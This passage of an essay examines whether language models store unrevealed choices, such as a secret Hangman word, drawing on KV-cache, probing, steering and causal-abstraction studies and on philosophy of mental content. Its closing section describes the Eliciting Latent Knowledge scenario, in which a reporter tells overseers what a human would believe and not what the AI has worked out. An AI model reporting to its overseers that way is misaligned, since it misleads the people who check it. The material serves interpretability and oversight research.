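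All four models were reasoning models, and in the plain condition Baldelli and colleagues deleted the reasoning after each turn. A model may well have chosen a word in its reasoning and lost it when the text was deleted. They saw this happen in Google's Gemini 3, which displayed a summary of its reasoning. In the first turn it chose "GALAXY" and drew six blanks. When asked whether the word had an A, it chose "JUNGLE" and answered no. The low scores are therefore better evidence of what happens when an interface discards a written choice than of whether a model that writes nothing down could store a choice in its activations.

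Three imaginary agents show how far the two kinds of test can be trusted:

| Agent | Encodes a choice before the question? | Sum of "yes" shares | Parallel conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" at random, one time in n | No | 1 | Passes about 8% of the time with five candidates |
| Encodes one secret but always answers "no" | Yes | 0 | Fails |
| Encodes nothing in advance but falls back on the same secret whenever asked | No | 1 | Passes |

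The last agent would pass any test that relies only on its answers.

### The agent that always picks "apple"

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that plain chat models cannot play such games properly. Write H for the conversation so far, x for the player's next message, and R(s, H, x) for the correct reply if the secret is s. A public-only agent is one whose reply y depends only on the visible conversation, perhaps with some randomness:

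y ~ π(· | H, x)

The paper proves that no public-only agent can guarantee both hidden-state consistency and public underdetermination. An agent has hidden-state consistency if, for some fixed secret s, all its replies equal R(s, H, x). It has public underdetermination if, until the rules of the game single out the secret, at least one other secret also fits the conversation.

The proof takes a point in the game at which two secrets, s and s′, both fit the conversation so far, and a question whose correct reply depends on which one is the secret. The conversation is the same in both cases, so a public-only agent gives the same reply, or chooses its reply with the same probabilities, and cannot always be right in both.

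An agent whose word is always "apple" seems to be a counterexample to the theorem. It is a public-only agent, because its reply, R("apple", H, x), depends only on the visible conversation and a fixed rule. It also seems to have both properties. All its replies fit one fixed secret, and after the player has guessed E, A and L, the board shows "a _ _ l e", which "ankle", "angle" and "amble" fit as well as "apple" does.

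The proof fails to exclude this agent because it relies on what would happen if the secret were s′, and this agent's secret is always "apple". Baldelli and colleagues correctly conclude that consistency "must fail for some secret", since the agent's replies would be wrong if the word were "ankle". But their definition requires consistency with only one fixed secret.

The proof shows that if a public-only agent's secret varies between games with the same visible conversation, the agent cannot answer correctly every time. To always answer correctly, it needs a secret that follows from the conversation and the agent's own rule, at least as far as any question could reveal. The player may still not know the secret, because the player does not know the rule, but someone with both the transcript and the model's weights could work out the secret.

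Baldelli and colleagues could reply that the task requires the agent to choose a secret privately, and that an agent with only one word never chooses. Their theorem holds if choosing means making a fresh random draw in every game, independent of anything visible, but neither of the two properties requires this. An agent could also vary its word from game to game without private memory. Chatbots open each game in slightly different words, and a fixed rule could pick the secret word from that wording. This would be a version of the coded message that Shanahan and colleagues mention.

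The Taboo models closely resemble the "apple" agent because, as Torrielli and colleagues point out, training stored a single secret word in each model's weights. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) checked such training by asking each model to think of a word and hint at it, then having GPT-4 rate how clearly the hints pointed to the intended word.

Ordinary models have weaker habits of the same kind. In the Hangman experiments, GPT-OSS 120B most often revealed the word "planet", GPT-OSS 20B "python" and Qwen3 235B "apple". The plain versions still failed most games, so often revealing the same word did not make their other answers consistent with it.

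### Where a choice could be stored

The theorem allows a model to choose "apple" at the start and keep it in its activations. For each token, every attention layer computes a key, which later positions use to find relevant material, and a value, which they retrieve. *Beyond tokens* (2026) defines the KV cache as the collection of these keys and values, which the model reuses as it writes. When a chatbot replies "Got it!", the values at those tokens could encode "apple", and a later position could retrieve them to answer a question about the letter P. The visible words would be the same if the model had no secret.

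An experiment on openly chosen numbers shows that cached activations can carry part of a choice. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026), Qwen3-4B had to give a number between 1 and 30, and in the selected example it answered 17. When Huang and Liu increased the activation of a single neuron just before the answer, the model wrote 15. Both answers start with 1, and the intervention stopped before the model processed that digit. So when the model went on to the second digit, the two runs had the same text but different cached activations. Huang and Liu traced part of the effect to the cache by exchanging keys and values between the runs. When they replaced the output of one attention head while the model processed the 1, the answer returned to 17.

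The researchers imposed this change themselves, and the model was about to write the number anyway. They do not claim to have explained why it prefers 17. But the example shows that a model can write the same token in two runs while its internal state leads to different numbers.

Activations can also preserve information from text that the model can no longer access. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) limited models' caches to the latest 512 tokens. Some models could still identify a code from four options after the code's tokens had dropped out of the cache, so later entries must have carried the information. Mistral 7B and Muse Glimmer stayed accurate, while Qwen2.5 models got much worse. This evidence is behavioural, so it does not show where in the cache the information was stored.

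This suggests that the activations of the visible reply might still encode "GALAXY" after the reasoning in which the model chose it is deleted, if the chat service kept those activations. The model computed them while it could still attend to the word. If the service instead recomputes the activations from the visible text alone, they will be the same as if the reasoning had never existed.

Even if a model can store a choice, training may not reward it for doing so. In ordinary training, the model predicts text written by others, including conversations in which somebody thinks of a number and reveals it later. The words before the reveal do not determine the number, so the best prediction spreads probability over several numbers. Training would reward a stored choice only if it included games in which the model's own later replies have to agree with each other.

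### Several answers at once

If training favours a spread, a model that claims to have chosen a number may instead hold several candidates, each with its own probability. Small models can encode probabilities over things they have not observed. In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov processes, random processes whose condition can only be inferred from their output. An ideal observer assigns a probability to each possible condition and updates these probabilities after every symbol. Shai and colleagues found that a linear map could recover them from the models' activations.

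Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, looked for something similar in Llama-3.2 3B as it reasoned through multiple-choice problems. At each token of its reasoning, they substituted other likely tokens, let the model continue many times, and counted the final answers. This gave a distribution over the answers the model might still reach. They trained linear probes to predict that distribution from the activation at the same token.

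The text of the model's reasoning might itself reveal the likely answers, so they also trained probes on the activations of another model, Gemma-2 2B, as it read the same text. They scored the predictions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures mismatch and is 0 for a perfect prediction. At layer 8, the probes scored 0.11 on Llama's own activations and 0.19 on Gemma's, while always predicting an even spread scored 1.53. So most of the information was available from the text, but Llama's activations seem to have contained some additional information about where Llama itself might go.

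Zur and colleagues also pushed the activations towards a particular answer. In one problem about profit and loss, this often worked before the model wrote the word "loss" and almost never afterwards. Across four problems, success correlated with the probability that the model would have reached that answer without the push (R = 0.64 on a logarithmic scale).

The study used only ten problems for the probes and four for the steering. The probes seem to have been tested on tokens from the same pieces of reasoning they were trained on, which makes prediction easier, although this should help the probes on both models. The smaller Gemma model might also have processed the text less well. Llama had already been given the problem, so the results concern answers to a question it had been asked. Still, they make it plausible that a state can encode several outcomes and their likelihoods before the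 model settles on one. If the state after "Got it!" were like this, it would contain a lot of information about numbers, but the claim to have chosen one would still be false.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have searched a model's activations for a secret that the model was free to choose and had not yet revealed. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) decodes hidden information layer by layer in the game Chameleon, but the model has to guess a word that the other players know. Researchers chose the secret for the Taboo models.

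The closest result on a silent choice is in *Hidden Commitment* (2026), in which a model reads two contradictory documents and answers from one of them. In a Qwen model, a direction at layer 13 identified the chosen document with an AUC of 0.994 while the model was forming its answer. Probes at the end of the prompt did much worse. The model may have chosen only as it began to answer, although *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that answers often stabilise before they appear in the text. The probes at the end of the prompt could also have been too weak to detect an earlier choice.

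If every guessing game opens with the same words, a probe has no differences between games to learn from. Researchers could vary the opening and train a probe to predict the later reveal from the activations at "Got it!". But a successful prediction would not show that the model had already chosen a word, because the opening might only influence which word it picks when asked. Researchers would also have to alter the activations the probe reads and check that the later answers about letters, candidates and the final word all change to match. Without such a test, they cannot tell a model that has stored "apple" from one that is merely disposed to say "apple". Whether that disposition could itself count as content depends on what gives a state its content.

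## What could make a state mean one thing when nobody has asked?

On the simplest theory of content, a state means whatever the model would answer if someone asked, so there is no difference between storing "apple" and being disposed to say it. If the model would say the ball is red, its state represents a red ball, and nobody needs to examine its activations to find out.

### Whatever it would answer

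If the model always writes its most probable token, its state h after the story gives exactly one reply, A(h, q), to each question q. The would-answer test treats this reply as what h represents about q. The test needs no probe or labels, and it resembles how we usually find out what people think.

However, the would-answer test leaves no question unsettled if someone insists on a short answer. The model will also give the person in the story a shoe size and the town a name. A capable model may reply that the story doesn't mention a colour, but that depends on how the question is worded. "What colour was the ball?" might get this reply, while "Name the ball's colour in one word" gets "red" from the same state. By the test, that state then both settles the colour and leaves it open.

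A defender could require the answer to stay the same when the question is reworded. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, takes a similar view of belief. He suggests that a model whose verdict changes with the prompt makes different judgments at different times and has no stable belief. He also describes a model that researchers edited to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model's answers did not reflect a single view of where the tower is. It advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not name the Eiffel Tower when completing "Rome has a tower called".

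Requiring stability rules out secrets that change from turn to turn, but it does not show whether the model had settled the ball's color before being asked, because a default such as "red" may stay the same however the question is worded.

### Plus and quus

The would-answer test also makes it impossible for a model to be wrong about its own state. Saul Kripke raised this problem for people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and who now answers "125" to 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, quus:

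x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions. If "plus" meant quus, the right answer is 5. The sceptic asks what fact about the person rules out that meaning.

Kripke rejected the reply that the person meant plus because they were disposed to answer 125. He objected that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, so no disposition distinguishes addition from a function that differs from it only for those numbers. People also make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry, the dispositional reply implies that they mean a different function, one that matches all their answers, and that they never make an error. Counting only the answers they would give under ideal conditions doesn't help if those conditions are defined as the ones in which they add correctly, because that definition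 assumes they meant addition.

By the would-answer test, Gemma 2 2B's states represent only the wrong sums it gives, and Qwen3-0.6B's states represent every conclusion as valid. Yet researchers found more accurate information inside both models. If a model's readout can distort what its state encodes, the answer cannot determine the state's content.

Kripke extended the argument to calculating machines. A machine can jam or wear out, and its physical make-up alone does not determine which outputs are malfunctions. We usually decide by asking what its designer intended. Nobody designed the functions that a language model computes internally, so the standard for what counts as a malfunction has to come from something else. Some philosophers look for it in the model's training.

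### Zebras without overcoats

The would-answer test correctly counts some things people have never thought about as beliefs. Daniel Dennett pointed out in the 1970s that people believe zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, even if they have never considered it. They agree at once when somebody mentions it, and it would be odd to say that they changed their minds. Philosophers call this tacit belief. It is hard to see how a brain could store each tacit belief separately, because there is no end to them. As Chalmers notes, a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q.

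Hartry Field proposed that a person explicitly represents a limited core of beliefs and also counts as believing their obvious consequences. Robert Audi opposed counting beliefs this broadly, and distinguished beliefs a person already holds from dispositions to form a belief. Someone who immediately agrees with a claim may have formed the belief only at that moment.

Their dispute is about entailed answers. Few people would say that Ullman already believed that 17 times 63 is 1,071 while he held the problem in his head, but getting to the product differs from getting to the answer about zebras mainly in how much work it takes. If information can be more or less explicit, as Kirsh holds, there may be no sharp point at which a belief that a person could derive becomes one they already hold.

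Chalmers's distinction between occurrent and dispositional attitudes is easier to apply to models. Occurrent attitudes are active now, and a network encodes them in its activations. Dispositional attitudes are inactive but available, and a network encodes them in its weights. A researcher studying what information a model is currently using should look for occurrent attitudes, but studying what the model could conclude if needed requires including dispositional ones too.

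Neither option gives the ball a colour. On a generous account of tacit belief, a model may believe that the blue ball is still in the box, because this follows from the story. A ball's colour, however, doesn't follow from its falling off a table. A model may have a dispositional belief that many balls are red, but that belief is about balls in general.

### Four ways to represent red

If the answers do not fix a state's content, perhaps its causes or effects do. Chalmers sorts many theories of content by whether they explain it by what causes the state (upstream) or by what the state does (downstream). We can compare these theories on two stories in which nobody asks about the colour: the original, which gives no colour, and the version with the tomato.

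*Informational* theories hold that a state represents what it carries information about. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, contrast Fred Dretske's strict definition, which requires the fact to have a probability of 1 given the state, with looser ones, which require only that the state raise the fact's probability. They regard successful probes as evidence that a model's states carry such information. In one case, probes identified what was on each square of an Othello board from the internal states of a model that had seen only lists of moves, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

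These theories sensibly imply that the state in the original story does not represent any particular colour, because it has no connection with one. In other cases they count too much as representation, for the same reason that mutual information does. On the looser definitions, the state after the tomato story would represent red even if the model had encoded only the tomato and inferred nothing, because the tomato makes red more likely. An informational theory needs a further restriction to distinguish an answer the model has computed from one entailed by what it has encoded.

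*Teleological* theories add a function, which a state acquires through evolution or learning. A frog snaps at small dark moving things because these have usually been flies. When it snaps at something inedible, it makes a mistake, even though it reacts as frogs always do. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) applies this idea to language models, with training in place of evolution. However, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a model never learns a distinction that never helps it predict the next token.

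Colour often does help with prediction. Suppose training made some direction in the activations sensitive to red things because this improved predictions. On a teleological theory, that direction has the function of marking things as red, whether or not a question follows. If it is active for the ball in the original story, the model represents the ball as red and has misread the story. The would-answer test leaves no room for this kind of error. If no colour direction is active for the ball, its colour may be unsettled.

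But training penalised wrong words rather than wrong colours, so the direction's function might only be to mark that the word "red" is likely to come up. The word can be likely without the colour being present, as in a story where the person is about to go red with embarrassment. Williams gives a similar example in which Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about Poland but right about what people write. He argues that the first stage of training rewards agreement with what people write, while later training on human ratings may support a different description of the model's task. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against inferring from the training objective that a model does nothing but predict words, a mistake they call the redescription fallacy.

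*Structural* theories start from a resemblance between two sets of relations, as when the distances between marks on a map correspond to the distances between towns. Williams discusses an experiment by Abdou and colleagues (2021), who gave older language models prompts containing colour words and compared the activations with a standard chart of perceived colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, although the match was modest.

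A match like this cannot settle the colour of the ball by itself, because some colour's activation will always be closest to any given activation. Choosing the closest would assign a colour to the ball in the original story, but it would also assign one to the word "into". Williams therefore requires the model to exploit the correspondence. Its later processing must be sensitive to the relations between activations, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the things they correspond to. Even then, the model may be exploiting a match with the statistics of colour words, which happen to mirror the colours themselves.

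In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that relations between activations represent relations between things only if some operation uses them. Attention is such an operation, since it compares activations with each other. After the original story, the ball's activation may lie slightly closer to the one for red than to the one for blue. If no later operation uses this difference, it has no content on a structural theory.

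On *interpretationist* theories, a system's beliefs and desires are the ones that make the best overall sense of it. In David Lewis's version, the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes and wants. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter only Karl's behaviour. An interpreter of the language model could say that the model takes the ball to have fallen, because that explains why its continuations mention the floor. The ball's colour isn't needed to explain them, so the interpreter has no reason to say that the model takes the ball to be any particular colour. After the tomato story, the interpreter may have no reason to say that the model takes the tomato to be red either, unless the colour affects a continuation or the interpreter considers how the model would have answered other questions. An interpreter who considers those answers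 is using the would-answer test again, though only as one part of the evidence.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions drawn from theories of representation, including information, structure and selection. Their argument supports the general claim that models represent the world, but it doesn't show that a particular activation represents a particular ball as red. Chalmers thinks that information works well as an account of content for perception and that use works better for abstract concepts, but that use alone often leaves the content indeterminate. He also warns that a concept can be found in a model without showing that the model holds a particular belief. Features for "ball" and "red" could both be active because the model takes the ball to be red, takes it not to be red, or is only supposing that it is red.

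### What the researcher contributes

All four theories are meant to identify content that a state has in itself. Hacohen and Vishne argue in *Neural Representations Without Original Content* that representations in neuroscience cannot have such content, because their content depends partly on what researchers want to explain.

Their main example, a 2013 study, is close to the case of a question nobody asked. Two monkeys watched a cloud of moving red and green dots, and a cue told them whether to report the main direction of movement or the main colour. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex encoded both features whichever one the cue specified, and the feature the monkeys were supposed to ignore still had a small effect on their choices. But the monkeys had learned to answer both questions, so the study does not show that a brain would encode a feature it had never needed.

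Hacohen and Vishne illustrate how one state can carry two features with a pair of neurons:

n₁ = X/2 + Y/2 and n₂ = X/2 − Y/2

The sum of the two neurons' activations is X and their difference is Y, but neither activation alone reveals X or Y. The same pair of numbers therefore corresponds to both features. Hacohen and Vishne hold that a representation must have one exclusive content, and that only the researcher's interests, not any natural fact about the neurons, can select X over Y.

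One could answer that the sum and the difference are separate vehicles, each with its own content. Even if Hacohen and Vishne are right, interests can only choose among correspondences that exist. They accept that a representation requires an objective correspondence between states of the vehicle and states of the world, and they say nearly every theory has this requirement. A researcher's interest in colour cannot give a ball a colour if neither the story nor the state contains one.

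The answer about sums and differences assumes that we know how to count vehicles. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace doubts that we do. Some philosophers concede that content depends on our interests but insist that the vehicles are real, because researchers can find the same patterns again with other tools and in other brains. Mace objects that nobody has a principled way to tell when two patterns are the same. When a neuron fires, the vehicle could be a single spike, a sequence of spikes or the rate of firing. Neuroscientists make patterns comparable by averaging or smoothing away their differences. Mace accepts this as good scientific practice but denies that it shows the patterns are real.

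Part of Mace's argument about brains is weaker for language models. Researchers can record every activation exactly and change one number without disturbing the rest, which no instrument can do in a brain. But they still have to decide what counts as the same vehicle. The activations for two red balls in different stories will differ in most of their entries. They might share a direction, a region or a pattern spread over several positions, and sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds divide the same activations differently. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that no single way of dividing up a network is the true one, and that researchers should judge each by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention.

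### Consistent about bananas

If researchers choose how to divide a state, they need constraints that prevent them from finding whatever they look for. One candidate is consistency. In a method called contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, a researcher turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "yes" (x⁺) and the other in "no" (x⁻). A probe then gives each text a probability p of being true. Nobody tells the probe which answers are right. It only has to minimise, on average over the questions:

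[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes probabilities near 0.5. The hope was that few things in a model besides its knowledge would make both terms small.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies both conditions perfectly. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it does not, and set p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the formula are zero. The property could be whether the ball is red or whether the story has an even number of words. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the formula, shows that any probe can be changed to classify the questions in any way without changing its score.

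The second term causes a further problem for open questions. If a probe assigns a probability of one half to the ball being red and one half to it not being red, its answers are consistent, but the term adds a penalty of 0.25. The penalty is zero if the probe assigns 1 to one answer and 0 to the other. The method therefore rewards a definite answer even when the state leaves the question unsettled.

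The theorems assume that the probe can compute the arbitrary property. Real probes are usually linear, so they may find only properties that the activations encode prominently, and truth may be one of these. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on models from that period by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance. With many random starting weights, the probes perfectly separated the prompts by the added word. In another test, the prompt said what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes learned to predict her opinion.

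Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, rather than Alice's opinion. Researchers could try to fix the approach by adding further consistency conditions, or by listing the few features that pass and picking out the model's own knowledge by hand. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that either would work, because representing what many different people believe helps a model predict human text, and those beliefs may be just as consistent as the model's own. Ordinary probes trained on correct labels did well in all their experiments, but someone must already know the answers to provide those labels.

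### An algorithm for any network

A stricter constraint is that a state's content should affect what the model does. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm with intermediate steps, such as "work out the colour, then name it", and look for a map that assigns part of the network's activation to each step. They test the map by activation patching, which should change the output as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

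Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the map can be as complicated as one likes. Any algorithm then matches any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
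- The network is large enough to arrange its parts in the same order as the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm.

The second assumption lets the map distinguish every input, and the third ensures that there is an activation for every output the algorithm requires. The second is also plausible for language models, given the proof and tests by Nikolaou and colleagues. The last limits "any algorithm" to those that give the same answers as the network, even if they compute them differently.

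Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem proves only that a map exists. The map relies on complete knowledge of the network, which they call extreme overfitting, and it may be impossible to learn from limited data or may fail on new inputs. But some of the maps they trained did work on new inputs. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". With powerful maps, the proposed algorithm perfectly fitted networks with random weights on held-out sentences, even though these networks could not do the task at all. In a simpler number-comparison task, though, one of the three algorithms stayed at around 50 per cent, probably because the map was still not powerful enough.

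The natural response is to allow only simple maps. In a model with 410 million parameters, linear maps scored almost perfectly only after the model had learned the task, while the most powerful map did so from the start. In this case, allowing only linear maps separated what the model had learned in training from what the map had added. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that models encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map could miss those. They see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Like probes, interventions may therefore create the answer they appear to find.

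### Four standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose that an internal representation counts as something like a belief to the extent that it meets four standards. Accuracy requires it to be right where we would expect the model to know the truth. Coherence requires it to be consistent, for instance by not treating a statement and its negation as both true. Uniformity requires the same way of reading the model to work across different subjects. Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output.

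The standards are stronger together than alone. The probe that separated bananas from sheds was coherent but useless for identifying positive reviews. A probe for Alice's opinion would be accurate as long as Alice was right, but would fail uniformity on texts that don't mention her. A complicated alignment map can pass a test of use, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would also work on a different subject.

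The original story doesn't determine the ball's colour, so a researcher couldn't measure accuracy there and would again have to rely on stories that do. Only uniformity would justify applying the result to the original story.

A strict probabilistic standard of coherence would give the model some probability for every statement, including "the ball is red", even if its state contained nothing about colour. It would therefore not distinguish that state from one that holds weighted alternatives. The standards are better suited to testing a candidate belief than to showing that a model has none.

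### Concepts the model may not have

Every test so far assumes that the question makes sense in the model's terms. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, explains why that assumption may be false. It describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might replace the diamond with a picture that fools the cameras. The AI's internal state may reflect the theft, so its developers train a second system, the reporter, to use that state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

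The developers can check the reporter's answers only in cases they understand. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in those cases. One translates what the AI has worked out, and the other predicts what a human would believe after watching the cameras. Their answers differ only when the cameras mislead people, which is when the answer matters most. Like the probe that learned Alice's opinion, the second reporter may give consistent answers about a human's beliefs rather than the AI's.

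The report also considers an AI that tracks the contents of the vault in concepts humans lack, none of which corresponds exactly to "the diamond". Even if its state contained all the relevant facts, there might be several ways to translate them into an answer. More information about the activations would not necessarily show which translation is right.

The same could happen if a model grouped colours differently from English. Suppose its state places the ball in a category that covers red and the darkest oranges. Researchers who had tested the model only on bright red balls might translate this category as "red", but their tests would support "red or dark orange" equally well. If the story is about a dark orange ball, the two translations differ on whether the model takes it to be red, just as plus and quus differ on 68 + 57.
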